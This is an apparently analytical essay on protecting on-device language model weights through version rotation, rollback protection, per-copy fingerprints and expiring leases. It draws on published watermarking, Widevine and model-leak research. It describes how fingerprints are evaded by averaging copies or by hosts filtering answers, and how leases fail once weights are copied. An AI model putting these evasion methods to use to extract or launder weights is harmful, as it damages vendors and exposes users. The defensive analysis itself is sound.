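Someone who wants to write fraudulent messages with a leaked phone model could usually do so with an open model of the same size. The leak adds almost nothing to what they can do, even if the model writes very convincing messages. The copy's loss of safeguards doesn't matter much either. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the safeguards on open models are easy to bypass because no one controls access to the models.

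A leaked model can help a criminal whose account a paid service would have closed. It loses that advantage over the paid service once an equally capable open model is available, because the criminal could use the open model instead.

Comparing each leak with what is already available can also understate the harm. If several models leak in turn, each slightly more capable than the last, each leak adds little to the one before, but together they may add a lot. A leak can also speed up the development of the open models it is compared with, since other developers can train their models on the leaked model's answers. Some of the harm people later do with those open models is then attributable to the leak.

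The lag matters most when a model has a dangerous skill that open models lack. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months at finding and exploiting software flaws, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder. In a later estimate, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, the best open model for such tasks, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

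The institute, known as AISI, describes this lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. A leak shortens that time. If open models would need six months to catch up with a closed model, but it leaks after two, attackers gain the skill four months early and defenders lose two thirds of their preparation time.

The extra harm that a leak makes possible each month falls to zero once open models have the same skill, but the total from earlier months does not shrink. Attackers may already have stolen data that they can publish at any time, or gained access to systems that they can still use.

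AISI calls the risk from releasing the weights of a dangerous model "persistent and irreversible". It is describing the whole risk of misuse, which can persist even when the extra harm from that model falls to zero. Once a second model with the same skill is freely available, the first is just as dangerous as before, but removing it would no longer help much. A report from October 2026 on Epoch AI's list shows how serious the remaining risk can be. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A leaked model that could do the same would now add little to the risk, but Firefox users would still be exposed to such attacks.

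A general model with a few billion parameters is unlikely to be the first to acquire such a skill, but a small model trained for one dangerous purpose might be. The average lag of open models would then be a poor guide to how fast the leaked model loses its value. If nobody else builds a similar model, the extra harm from the leak could continue for many years.

### What does not age with the model

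Some information in a leaked model keeps its value however good other models become. Models can memorise parts of their training data, and someone with the weights can try to recover those parts. If the data included a person's medical history or private messages, that person remains at risk even after better open models are released.

The privacy risk from a leaked model may increase with time. A vendor running the model on its own server can limit the number of questions a customer asks and block answers that look like personal data, but an attacker with a copy can make as many attempts as they like and inspect the model's internal calculations. They can also keep the file until someone invents a better way to recover data. If a person asks the vendor to delete their records, the vendor can train its next model without them, but the leaked copy still contains whatever it memorised.

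The number of secrets that can be recovered from a leaked model depends on its training data. A small model trained on public web pages probably contains few. One that a company has fine-tuned on its customers' messages could contain many, and its *L* would not measure how long they stay sensitive. The only dependable protection is to keep private data out of the training set, or to train the model with a method that limits what it can memorise about any one person.

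Scammers can also use a copy of a vendor's filter to look for messages that get through, as researchers did with Apple's text filter. The copy's value for this doesn't depend on how well other models perform, because even a much better free filter doesn't help people whose phones still run the old one.

That value lasts until the vendor has replaced the filter everywhere, and sometimes longer. Two filters with similar designs and training data often make similar mistakes, so a message that fools the old one may also fool its successor. To make an attacker's copy useless, the vendor has to train a filter that is different enough and get it onto the phones in use, including those that no longer receive updates.

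## Replacing the model and its keys with every version

A vendor can release a better version with new keys instead of waiting for free models to overtake a leaked one. Version rotation means replacing both the model and its keys at each release. It puts the vendor in a position similar to a film studio's after its copy protection is broken, because the attacker doesn't yet have the next version.

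### From one version to the next

A complete rotation has five steps:

1. The vendor trains a new version of the model, which changes the weights.
2. It encrypts the new file under a new content key.
3. It gives the content key only to devices in good standing. These are devices whose keys it has not revoked and whose software has no known flaw that would expose the weights.
4. Each device deletes the old file once the new one works.
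5. Each device refuses to return to older software, so that attackers can't bring back a flaw the vendor has fixed.

A device is online when it downloads a model, so a server can withhold the content key from it, as in streaming. Deleting the old file frees space for honest users, but an attacker will have copied it elsewhere.

Google and Apple already carry out several of these steps. Chrome checks for a new version of Gemini Nano when it starts, and once a day for new adapters, the small supplementary sets of weights that some features add to the base model. It downloads a new model in the background and switches to it without a pause, although a request running at that moment may fail. Google says every update is a complete download because the weights can differ so much between versions that working out and applying the differences could be slow. Each new base model also needs new adapters.

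Apple's on-device model changes with the operating system. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* lists a new model for iOS 26.4 and another for iOS 27. For a time, developers could train adapters for their own apps. *Foundation Models adapter training* explains that an adapter fits only one version of the model, so developers had to train a new adapter whenever Apple changed the model. The training tools do not work with iOS 27. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's forum, a developer asked for updated tools and learned that Apple had stopped supporting adapters.

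Both companies present these updates as ways to improve the model and keep features working, and neither describes them as protection against extraction. Chrome may not use a content key for Gemini Nano, since the person who posted the model in 2024 described no decryption. Still, Google can replace a 4 GB file on a very large number of computers without their owners having to do anything, and a vendor rotating its models for secrecy would need the same ability.

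### Blocking a return to older software

A security fix achieves little if an attacker can reinstall the software that lacks it. For example, someone could return a phone to an older operating system with a known flaw, use the flaw to obtain the device key, and decrypt the newest model with it. Rollback protection stops them from reinstalling the older system.

The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* explains that an Android phone records the most recent version of Android it has run, in storage that reveals tampering, and refuses to start an older one, a check known as rollback protection. Each system image carries a number for this check, which rises as developers find and fix security flaws, according to the same document. Google made rollback protection compulsory for phones that launched with Android Pie, as XDA Developers' *Android Oreo’s rollback protection required on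 phones launching with Android Pie* reported. Older devices may be exempt if they launched without the underlying startup checks and cannot add them.

Apple uses a server to decide whether an iPhone may install a given version of its system. Before installing it, the phone sends Apple cryptographic values for the parts of the software, its own chip number and a random number. According to Apple's *Secure software updates*, the server checks that the company still allows that version and then signs an approval that includes the chip number. Apple says this prevents people from copying an older system from one device to another, and that the random number helps prevent them from reusing an old approval. Apple can withdraw permission within weeks. It released iOS 18.6 on 29 July 2025 and had stopped approving it by 22 August, after a newer release fixed a serious flaw, according to 9to5Mac's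 *Apple stops signing iOS 18.6, blocking downgrade from both iOS 18.6.X updates* (2025).

Both systems mainly protect owners from other people. Android's designers wanted to stop an intruder from reinstalling an old system to take permanent control of the phone, and Apple mentions the theft of user data. The same protection hinders an owner who wants to extract a model, but that owner can choose never to install the update. The vendor therefore has to withhold the new model from devices with old software. Apple in effect does this by shipping its new model with the new operating system. A company that delivers a model through a browser or an app has to check the device's software separately.

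Rollback protection has no effect on weights that someone has already moved to another computer.

### How much the new version has to change

Suppose the current weights leak. What the vendor gains from its next release depends on how much better the new model is.

If the vendor ships the same weights under new keys, it gains nothing, because the leaked copy already contains everything the new keys protect. If it makes only small changes, perhaps to correct a few faults, the leaked copy keeps most of its value. For instance, people who compared Meta's Llama 3 8B with its immediate successor rated the two about equally. But if the new model is much better, customers lose interest in the old one, and the leaked copy becomes commercially obsolete.

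The gain from replacing a model comes from the improvement in the new version, and the number of weights that change is a poor measure of that improvement. A vendor can rearrange and rescale weights so that the file looks very different but the model gives exactly the same answers. The new keys protect the improvement only until attackers extract the new version.

### How much value frequent releases protect

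Suppose each version is worth the same amount every month until the vendor replaces it after *D* months, and nothing afterwards. (*D* is now the time between versions, not the delay before a revocation.) With a time to break of *C* months, the probability that attackers have not yet extracted a version after *t* months is e^(−*t*/*C*). The protected share of a version's value is the average of this probability over its *D* months:

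(1/*D*) ∫₀^*D* e^(−*t*/*C*) d*t* = *C*(1 − e^(−*D*/*C*))/*D*

If *C* is six months and the vendor releases a new version every year, the protected share is 6 × (1 − e^(−2))/12, or 43%. With a new version every three months, it is 79%.

This assumes that attackers have to start again with each version. But the same program often loads both the old weights and the new ones, so a flaw in that program may expose both. If the old attack works immediately on the new version, *C* and the protected share are both close to zero. Even if attackers needed a day to repeat the attack, the vendor would protect only about 1% of the value of a three-month version.

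In an intermediate case, the old break works on half of all new versions. Let *b* be the probability that attackers have extracted a version by the time the vendor replaces it. The next version is exposed from the start with probability *b*/2, so in the long run *b* = 1 − (1 − *b*/2)e^(−*D*/*C*). Solving for *b* and multiplying the earlier share by 1 − *b*/2 gives the third column of the table, where *C* is again six months.

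| Months between versions (*D*) | Every version needs a new break | Old break works half the time | Old break always works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 43% | 23% | near 0% |
| 6 | 63% | 39% | near 0% |
| 3 | 79% | 56% | near 0% |
| 1 | 92% | 80% | near 0% |

Apple's last two model changes came roughly half a year apart, which corresponds to the second row if *C* is six months. To move up a column, a vendor has to repair the software that attackers exploited as well as replace the model.

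The table also overstates the benefit of small updates, because it gives an old version no value once its successor appears. Suppose instead that a copy of each version is worth 90% as much as a copy of the next. If the newest leaked version is *k* releases behind the current one, the vendor can protect only 1 − 0.9^*k* of the current version's value.

If *C* is six months and attackers need a new break for each version, a vendor that improves its model by this much every three months protects 17% of the value in the long run. Saving up the same improvements for one release a year would protect 16%, so at this pace of improvement, releasing four times as often makes almost no difference.

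If the model improved so fast that a copy lost half its value every three months, the vendor would protect 56% with releases every three months and 41% with yearly ones. Frequent releases would then help, but most of the gain would still come from the faster improvement.

These shares measure commercial value. The harm that someone can do with an old version may not decline when a new one appears. In that case, the share of harm prevented by delaying extraction is *C*/(*C* + *L*), where *L* is the time constant of the harm. If *C* is six months, that share is 50% when *L* is also six months but only 9% when *L* is five years, and it approaches zero as *L* grows. Version rotation could also add to the harm, since each release puts a more capable model where attackers can extract it.

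### A different fingerprint in every copy

AACS LA can use sequence keys to work out from a pirated film which players could have decrypted it. A model vendor can try something similar by hiding a different mark, called a fingerprint, in each device's copy of the model. If a copy leaks, the vendor reads the fingerprint to identify the device and refuses that device the content key for the next version.

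Researchers also use the word for marks that are the same in every copy, which can prove who owns a model but not who leaked it. For instance, *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added ownership marks to the models in 327 of 403 Android apps that had already been released. An app store could use such marks to find stolen models, but all customers of an app would have the same mark.

*Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to give each copy of an on-device model its own fingerprint. The vendor adds small branches to the model and trains two versions of each, one clean and one marked. A marked branch makes the model give a preset answer to a secret input, called a trigger. The vendor makes each copy by choosing the clean or the marked version of every branch, so 28 branches allow 2²⁸, or about 268 million, different copies. To identify a leaked copy,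 the vendor enters the triggers and checks which ones produce their preset answers. The team tested 1,000 copies and identified every one correctly. The branches increased the number of parameters by less than 2%.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues at the computer maker Lenovo took a different approach in *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025). They alter numbers in the embedding layer, the part of a language model that converts pieces of text into numbers, so that the altered numbers in each user's copy approximately satisfy a different set of secret equations. The vendor can then check a leaked file against every user's equations. The method requires no further training, but the vendor needs the file itself, not just the model's answers.

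*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes a way to mark each licensee's copy of a model that uses only some of its parts, called experts, for each piece of text. Secret triggers make a marked copy choose particular experts, and those choices represent the licensee's code. The researchers identified the right licensee in up to 100% of tests with access to the weights, and in at least 98.8% with only the probabilities the model gave to its possible next words.

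### Fingerprints after fine-tuning and merging

Someone who has extracted a model may fine-tune it before passing it on, to remove the fingerprint or to adapt the model to a new task. Zhang and colleagues found that more than 99% of a code's digits survived fine-tuning. That rate may still be too low for a product with hundreds of millions of users. If each of 28 digits has a 99% chance of surviving, independently of the others, all of them survive only about 75% of the time. If nearly every possible code is assigned to a customer, a code with one wrong digit would probably identify an innocent one. The vendor would need a longer code with spare digits for detecting errors.

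The Lenovo method has a similar difficulty with large numbers of users. Guo and colleagues estimated a 99.96% chance of reading a fingerprint after fine-tuning and a 0.007% chance of matching at least one wrong user among 100,000. By the same formula, the chance of a wrong match rises to about 7% among 100 million users. For Gemma-2B, the smallest model they tested, it rises from 0.2% among 100,000 users to nearly 90% among 100 million. The vendor could reduce this risk by marking more positions or accepting only the best match.

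Studies disagree about whether ownership marks survive merging. *KinGuard* (2026) merged a marked LLaMA2-7B with a model specialised in mathematics. Its own mark could still be detected nearly 100% of the time, but the merging rapidly erased two earlier kinds, including a version of a scheme called IF. In *DNF* (2026), however, IF was fairly resistant to merging in a Mistral model. It also survived fine-tuning in all tests, while another scheme, HashChain, survived in none. How long a mark lasts seems to depend on both the scheme and the model, so a vendor can't rely on results for a different scheme or model.

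Sometimes a vendor has only text that it suspects a leaked model wrote. *OpenMarkX* (2025) describes how to train weights to leave a statistical mark in the text they generate. When set to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked text, the detector identified 70% of marked text after 300 steps of fine-tuning, but only 37% after 1,500.

A dishonest company can also run a leaked model on its own servers and control which answers the vendor sees. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) showed that such a host could evade ten recent fingerprinting schemes. It evaded eight of them every time, and the model remained useful. Such evasion matters less when someone posts the weights publicly, as with Mistral's miqu, because the vendor can then test the file on its own computers.

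### Collusion

An attacker with copies from two devices can compare or combine them, which would achieve nothing if the copies were identical. Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* that averaging the weights of two copies defeated earlier fingerprints for image generators with almost no effort, and that the combined model still produced good images. *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026) reports that combining two copies of a personalised sound file prevented tracing in 87.7% to 99.7% of trials with five systems.

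One defence against colluders is to let fingerprints overlap. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) trained models to give unusual answers to secret questions and assigned each question to a random selection of copies. Any small group of copies then has some questions in common. Colluders who compare their models see the same answer to those questions from each copy, so they have no reason to suppress it.

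In simulations with 2,048 copies, the team nearly always identified at least one member of a group of three once there were more than 2,048 secret questions in total. Each copy needed about 500 of them. A model can hold far more, since the team fitted 24,576 into one with 8 billion parameters without much loss of quality. When a model started with 8,192 questions, more than 60% survived fine-tuning.

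The number of questions needed grows slowly with the number of copies but steeply with the number of colluders, *K*. The team's upper bound is proportional to 2^*K* × *K*^(*K*+1), so it is about 770 times higher for groups of five than for groups of three. The researchers considered large groups unlikely in practice, because colluders would have to run all their models for every request. However, colluders who average their copies into one model only have to run that one. Business licensees may hesitate to conspire with each other, but a phone maker can't count on groups being small, because one person can buy five phones.

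The other designs also have limits. In one configuration, Guo and colleagues could detect up to eight users who had averaged their copies, but detection became harder as the group grew. Liu and colleagues use codes that resist collusion up to a group size the vendor chooses in advance. *BlackCATT* (2026), which covers jointly trained models, points out that a participant might leak an earlier version with a weaker mark. Users could do the same under version rotation if the vendor improves its fingerprints over time.

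Fei and colleagues try to make collusion useless instead of tracing it. They rearrange, rescale and change the signs of some weights differently for each user. Each copy works normally, but a model made by averaging two copies produces poor images. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the score rose from 23 to 79. The method works only as long as attackers can't undo the changes. Zhang and colleagues found that swapping branches between two copies badly damaged the model, but they did not test averaging whole models.

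Even if tracing succeeds, excluding the device may not delay the attacker for long, because after a class break they can buy another device and repeat the extraction. Tracing is more useful as a deterrent, but for that the vendor has to connect the device to a person. Mistral had given early access to a limited number of customers, but phones change hands, and malicious software can copy files without the owner's knowledge. A vendor that cuts off a traced device may therefore punish someone who did nothing wrong.

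### Making millions of different copies

Training a separate model for each device would be far too expensive for a mass-market product, so recent designs train the marked parts once and combine them to make each copy. Zhang and colleagues needed between 21 minutes and two and a half hours to train the marked parts for each model they tested, and 4.43 milliseconds to assemble a copy. At that speed, one machine could assemble 100 million copies in about five days, although storing and sending them would take much longer. The vendor would have to train new marked parts for each new base model.

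Delivery is likely to be the larger expense. When everyone gets the same file, a delivery network can store it near customers and send it out repeatedly. If 100 million devices each need a different 4 GB file, the vendor has to store 400 petabytes or build each file on request.

The vendor could send every user the same base model plus small branches specific to that user, but an attacker might then discard the branches. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by adding random numbers to some of the base weights and subtracting them in the branches, so that neither part works properly without the other. But the random numbers differ for each user, so part of the base model has to differ as well.

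A model vendor could compromise by adapting the sequence keys of AACS. Just as a disc can carry several variants of a passage, the vendor could put both versions of all 28 branches in one file and give each device the keys to one version of each. Everyone would download the same file, and the fingerprint would depend on the keys. But the base model would also be the same for everyone, so the vendor would lose the protection that the random numbers provide.

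### What users pay for rotation

Replacing a 4 GB model every three months requires 16 GB of downloads a year, and replacing it every month requires 48 GB. On a connection of 20 megabits per second, each download takes about 27 minutes. The computer also has to store both versions until it switches to the new one.

Android Authority's *Is Chrome's 4GB 'weights.bin' file spyware?* (2026) reported that some Chrome users objected to even one such download. Google said in a statement quoted in PhoneArena's *Chrome is silently reserving 4GB on your device for no apparent reason* that in February it began letting users turn off and remove the model, after which Chrome no longer downloads or updates it. Users who put up with large downloads to get a better model may be less willing to accept them just to protect the vendor's secrets.

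New weights also change the model's answers. Apple tells developers to retest their prompts with each new version and to keep separate prompts for different versions if necessary. In Chrome, a website's code can't find out which version of the model it is using.

Adapters made these changes more burdensome. Each took up about 160 MB, and Apple recommended 100 to 1,000 training examples for basic tasks and more than 5,000 for complex ones. Developers whose customers had different versions of the model needed a separate adapter for each version. Every additional release requires this kind of work, even if the new model is hardly better than the old one.

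When devices no longer receive security updates, the vendor can stop supporting their version of the model, but their owners then lose features that still worked. If the vendor keeps sending these devices new models, attackers can use a flaw that will never be fixed on them to extract each version as it comes out. Extracting a version takes only one such device, so the protected share falls to nearly zero however secure the newer devices are.

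The streaming services that still supported the discontinued Nexus 5 limited the damage by sending the phone only low-quality video. A model vendor can similarly leave old devices with the version they have, or give them a smaller model whose leak it could tolerate.

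## Models that expire

When a vendor stops sending new models to an old phone, the last one stays on it. A lease can make that model unusable too, because permission to run it expires unless the vendor renews it, much as a film rental expires after a few days.

### How a lease works

| Step | What happens | What the vendor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The device downloads the model, encrypted under a content key | The device never leaves the decrypted weights where its owner can read them |
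| Licence | The vendor's server checks the device and sends a licence, which contains an end date and the content key in a form only that device can unlock | Nobody has extracted the device key or can change the end date |
| Check | Before running the model, the program compares the end date with a clock | The clock is right and the owner has not altered the program |
| Renewal | The device goes online before the end date and receives a later one | The device accepts renewals only from the vendor, and each of them only once |
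| Erasure | If no renewal arrives, the device erases the content key and any decrypted weights | No other copy of either exists |

Video services already use licences that expire. Microsoft's *License and Policies* describes a subscription for its PlayReady system in which each monthly payment brings a licence that ends a month later. The player has to check the end date against its clock and refuse an expired licence. Rentals often have two limits. Fora Soft, which develops video software, says a typical rental allows 30 days to start the film and 48 hours to finish it. Verimatrix's *Widevine Claims* lists a setting for how long a Widevine licence lasts, but the licence has no time limit unless the service sets one.

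Erasing the content key protects the model against attacks that don't exist yet. If a device has erased its only copy of the key, someone who breaks into it a year later finds an encrypted file but no key to open it. This protection fails if the owner copied the device's storage before the end date and can restore it. According to Google, Android's key store records whether a key is protected against this kind of rollback. Erasure also fails if every device received the same content key, since a key extracted from any one of them opens all the saved files.

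### A clock the owner cannot set back

The simplest way to extend a lease is to change the date on the device. Microsoft's *Time Restrictions* explains that the company's older system for Windows Media let a service delete a licence when someone set the clock back, or disable it until they corrected the clock, though neither happened by default. A service could also allow a grace period, in hours, for a device whose clock had lost the time, which can happen without tampering.

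PlayReady is stricter and does not let a player without a trusted clock use time-limited licences at all, according to Microsoft's *Trusted clocks*. Microsoft accepts either a hardware clock designed to resist tampering or a clock that resists being turned back. Players can set both kinds from a time server described in *Secure clock services*. *Best Practices for License Policies* also recommends giving each rental a start date as well as an end date, so that the film also won't play if the clock is set to before the start date.

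Commercial software has the same problem. Thales' *How Sentinel LDK Protects Time-based Licenses With V-Clock* describes a licence manager that reads the computer's clock at startup and then counts the time itself. A program like this can detect a clock that jumps backwards, but it has more trouble when the computer's owner controls the time from startup.

An Android app can attach an end date to a key, but according to Google's *Android Keystore system*, the phone's secure hardware doesn't usually enforce that date because it normally has no independent, secure clock. The operating system enforces it instead, so an owner who has taken over the operating system can get around it. To enforce the date, the secure hardware would have to get the time from a trusted source, such as a remote time server.

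Some phones have a separate security chip, of a type Google calls StrongBox. Google's *Keys and credentials* requires this chip to have an internal clock that is accurate to within 10% and that the main processor can't manipulate. A clock running 10% slow would extend a 30-day lease on a model to about 33 days, which hardly matters.

Film studios include clock requirements in their contracts. A clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Secure Clock Clause in Contracts* requires the protection system to detect clock tampering and then revoke the licences for all time-limited content on the device.

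### How expiry has fared for films

A secure clock is of little use if the owner can change the end date. *Formal Security Analysis of Widevine through the W3C EME Standard* (Delaune, Lallemand and colleagues, 2024) examined whether a subscriber could do that. EME is the standard web pages use to communicate with protection systems such as Widevine.

When the Widevine module on a device requests a licence, it stores the time of the request. The licence contains a duration, which the module adds to that time to get the end date. A renewal contains a new duration and a counter that has to be higher than the last one, so that nobody can reuse an old renewal. It also contains a code, computed with a secret key that the module shares with the server, which lets the module reject forgeries.

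The team translated these rules for Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols. Tamarin assumes that the encryption is unbreakable and that an attacker can intercept, change and forge messages. It searches for either a proof that a security goal always holds or a sequence of steps that violates it. Tamarin had no built-in way to represent duration, so the researchers added a clock. The attacker could choose how long to wait between steps, but time could only move forward.

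Widevine failed three of the eight goals checked, all of them concerning renewals. Under certain conditions, the module could retain secret keys from a message even after rejecting it as a forgery. A subscriber could exploit this to approve their own renewals with any end date. The content key stayed secret, so the flaw let a subscriber watch a film for longer but did not give them a decrypted copy.

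The researchers did not carry out the attack, to avoid legal trouble, and they noted that some versions of Widevine may not behave this way. Their fix ties each session to one server's certificate and has the server sign the first licence with its private key. With these changes, they used Tamarin to prove all eight goals for both the Android and the desktop protocol. They reported the problem to Widevine in March 2024 and had received no answer when the paper went to press.

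The proof assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with the clock and that the module has no software flaws. Both assumptions matter a great deal for leases. Delaune and colleagues excluded attacks on the module because a flawed module makes any protection system trivial to break. A year later, in *Narrowbeer* (2025), Roudot and Sabt tested Widevine on desktop computers against an attacker who interferes with the operating system and browser around it. They concentrated on where the module gets its random numbers and time, and found practical flaws in how it keeps licences fresh and makes them expire.

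Widevine no longer relies on desktop browsers to enforce an end date offline. In March 2025 Axinom told its customers that browsers would stop storing licences for offline viewing, starting with Chrome 140 on 2 September. The only licences left are streaming licences, which are valid while the film is playing. The change also affects desktop applications built on browser code. Axinom gave no reason in its notice, so it is unclear whether either piece of research influenced the change.

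A streaming service can require a connection because the film arrives over it. An on-device model is already on the device and should work offline, so it resembles a downloaded film with an offline licence, an arrangement that Widevine stopped supporting on desktop computers. A model vendor could require a connection every time the model starts, but customers would then lose one of the main reasons for having the model on the device.

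### A copy made during the lease

Even if the clock is secure, nobody can forge a renewal, and the device always erases the key on time, the device still has to compute with usable weights during the lease. Anyone who copies those weights during the lease has a model that never expires, because the end date is in the licence, which only the licensed program reads. The weights are the same numbers they would have been without a lease.

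Expiry therefore affects only copies that stay inside the licensed program. Delaune and colleagues found a different failure, in which a subscriber could extend the lease but still depended on the Widevine module, and the repair stopped this. Someone who has extracted the weights needs neither the module nor the lease, so no repair to the renewal protocol affects them.

Shorter leases don't help much either. Once an attacker can read the decrypted weights, copying 4 GB at 1 GB per second takes four seconds, and even a one-day lease is more than 20,000 times as long.

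A lease sets a deadline only for attackers whom the vendor refuses to renew. If the time to break (*C*) is six months and a refused device has 30 days left, the chance of extracting the model in time is 1 − e^(−1/6), or 15%. But the attacker can try again with other devices, and after twelve devices with 30 days each, the chance is 1 − e^(−2), or 86%. An attacker who renews on time has no deadline, and the vendor usually can't identify that attacker before the model leaks.

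### What a lease does achieve

Most people never try to extract a model, and a lease gives the vendor a good deal of control over their devices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts closed models, which a company runs on its own servers and can fix for everyone at once, with open-weight models, whose developers can't guarantee that users will adopt an update. It also notes that products built on open-weight models inherit their flaws. A leased model falls between the two. The vendor can't repair it on a device that stays offline, but can be fairly sure that a device that hasn't been tampered with will stop using the faulty version by a known date.

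The attack on Apple's language model shows why a lease might be useful. Apple's fix reached only people who installed the update. Under a lease, the old version would have stopped working on devices that weren't updated, although their owners would have lost the features that depend on the model.

The vendor has to choose the length of a licence in advance. A server can send a renewal that shortens the licence, but as Delaune and colleagues note, it can't force the device to load the renewal. An owner who wants to keep a withdrawn model can block the renewal and use the model until the original end date.

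Leases also reduce the number of retired devices that contain a readable model. Suppose 20 million devices go out of use each year and spend five years in drawers and second-hand shops. Without leases, about 100 million of them would contain a readable model at any time. With a 30-day lease, at most 1.6 million would. This matters most after the vendor has fixed a flaw in current devices, because the retired ones still have it. If their leases have run out and the vendor refuses to renew them, an attacker who buys a retired device gets an encrypted file. The same applies to a phone that no longer receives security updates.

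Leases on retired phones make no difference, though, while some phone in use has a flaw that exposes the same weights.

Chrome already deletes its model, Gemini Nano, automatically, without any licence or key. Google explains that the browser does this when free disk space falls below a threshold, when a company's administrator disables the feature, or when the user has gone 30 days without meeting the conditions for having the model. Those conditions can include how capable the computer is and whether anything on it uses the model. Chrome can delete the model at any time, even while it is processing a request. It doesn't download the model again until a website or other program requests it, and it removes the adapters after another 30 days.

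Google presents deleting the model as a way to keep computers from running out of space. The effect is much like that of a lease, because a browser loses the model if its owner stops using the AI features. An employer can also remove the model from all the computers it manages. However, Chrome deletes only its own file, so the copy of Gemini Nano on Hugging Face is unaffected.

### Expiry inside the weights

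An end date in the weights themselves would be more useful, since every copy would include it. But a network has no clock. It turns inputs into outputs by fixed arithmetic, so the same inputs give the same outputs in any year.

The vendor would have to supply the date as an input. Suppose it trains a network whose answer to a question *x* on date *d* is *f*(*x*, *d*), and the answers are good only if *d* falls before the end of the lease. Anyone who runs the network can pick an acceptable date *d*₀ and always enter that one. The result,

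*g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*, *d*₀),

is a model without an end date. The owner doesn't have to change a single weight.

Secret tokens have the same weakness. The vendor could issue a new one every month and train the network to require it, but a network that accepts January's token in January will also accept it in June. To reject old tokens, a program needs either the true date or a fresh random number that the vendor's server must include in its reply. The owner of the computer running the program can control both, and Roudot and Sabt attacked both in Widevine.

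A language model might instead infer the date from what people write to it. For example, the vendor could train it to stop answering when a text mentions events after its training. This would be harder to get around with a false date, because the owner can't falsify every text they want the model to read. But the model would have to judge that time had passed from unfamiliar names and events, so it would sometimes refuse honest users who were writing fiction or asking about an obscure town. An owner could also fine-tune the model on recent texts with normal answers, which might well remove the behaviour.

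Published designs come close to expiry without quite reaching it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SpikeTimer*, describe a network that works only if its input contains a token at the right time. They use spiking neural networks, which process information as sequences of brief pulses, and recordings from cameras that register changes in brightness. Each recording has 16 frames. The team trained the networks on three versions of the data:

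- recordings with the token in the authorised frames, labelled correctly
- recordings without the token, labelled wrongly
- recordings with the token in every frame, also labelled wrongly

The networks classified about 99% of handwritten digits correctly with the correct token and about 9% without it, slightly worse than random guessing. Adding the token to every frame did no better on digits. On hand gestures, it raised accuracy to 26% with some tokens, far below the 93% that authorised users got.

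The protection depends on the length of the authorised period. In a test with pictures of objects, accuracy without the token was 11% when eight of the 16 frames were authorised. When only one frame was authorised, accuracy without the token was 63%, almost as high as with it.

Yang and colleagues call the token a time-bound credential, but "time" here means a position within the recording. The same token in the same frames will still work next year, so the credential doesn't expire. Someone who has only the weights may have trouble guessing the token. When the team tried to reconstruct it, the networks reached at most 32% accuracy. On a customer's device, however, some program has to add the token to each recording, and an owner who can extract the weights can probably also copy the token from that program.

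The SpikeTimer networks also resisted fine-tuning, but in a test that favoured the defence. The team fine-tuned the object network on gestures and the gesture network on objects, and neither got much better at its original task without the token. A thief would be more likely to fine-tune a network on the task it was built for, which the experiment did not test. Yang and colleagues remark that someone with the original training data could train a new network instead. A vendor would most need to worry about a thief between these two extremes, who has a modest number of labelled examples.

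Other designs restrict a model by something other than time. *Efficient Low-Latency Dynamic Licensing for Deep Neural Network Deployment on Edge Devices* (Pham, Tran and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that keeps a model's weights in an online database and sends each customer only some of them. In its example, paying customers get a model that is 98% accurate, and everyone else gets a version with some weights set to zero, which is 70% accurate. Setting a false date on the device does not restore the accuracy, because the missing weights are not stored there. But a customer who has received the weights for the more accurate model keeps them after the subscription ends. Fine-tuning might also recover part of the lost accuracy, since Pham and colleagues use it to repair models after removing small weights.

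In *Safeguarding Language Models via Self-Destruct Trapdoor* (2026), Katz, Alon and colleagues replace selected weights in a language model with values that cause a numerical error, and so a crash, when the model starts to produce harmful text. A similar trap could perhaps make a model crash after a set date, but it would need some sign of the date in the input, and the crash depends on the number format the program uses for arithmetic. Someone who runs a copy in their own program chooses both the input and the number format.

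Some researchers try to make a stolen model hard to adapt. The survey *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2023) describes a method that rearranges a network so that it gives the same answers as before, but even slight changes to its weights ruin those answers. If the method works, it protects against fine-tuning, but it doesn't stop someone from running the copy unchanged and entering an old date.

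An AI model's "expiration date" can also mean, more modestly, the point at which it is due for retraining. VentureBeat's *Could expiration dates for AI systems help prevent bias* reports a proposal, inspired by food labels, for models that notify their developer when they reach that point. This protects users from outdated predictions and works well enough when the person running the model wants to know that it is due for retraining.

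### Offline use and closed servers

A longer lease is more convenient for users but leaves a faulty model in use for longer. The table assumes that devices renew only when a lease ends, and that the vendor withdraws the model at a random point during the lease.

| Length of lease | Longest use without a connection | Average time until an offline device stops using a withdrawn model | Renewals per day for 100 million devices |
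|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours | 100 million |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 3.3 million |
| 1 year | 1 year | 6 months | 270,000 |

A one-day lease would be nearly as restrictive as requiring a permanent connection. The vendor would also learn every day which devices are still in use, and some people choose on-device models for privacy. A one-year lease would suit almost everyone, but many models built for phones have a shorter commercial life than that, so a model could lose most of its value before its first lease ran out.

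Renewal also fails when the licence server is down. DoveRunner's *Temporary Widevine DRM License Failure Due to Google Widevine Cloud Issue* reports that a fault in Google's licence servers once blocked new Widevine licences for two hours at every provider that used the servers. If 100 million devices with 30-day leases all waited until the last moment to renew, an outage of that length would disable the model on about 280,000 of them. It would have little effect on devices that start trying to renew a week early.

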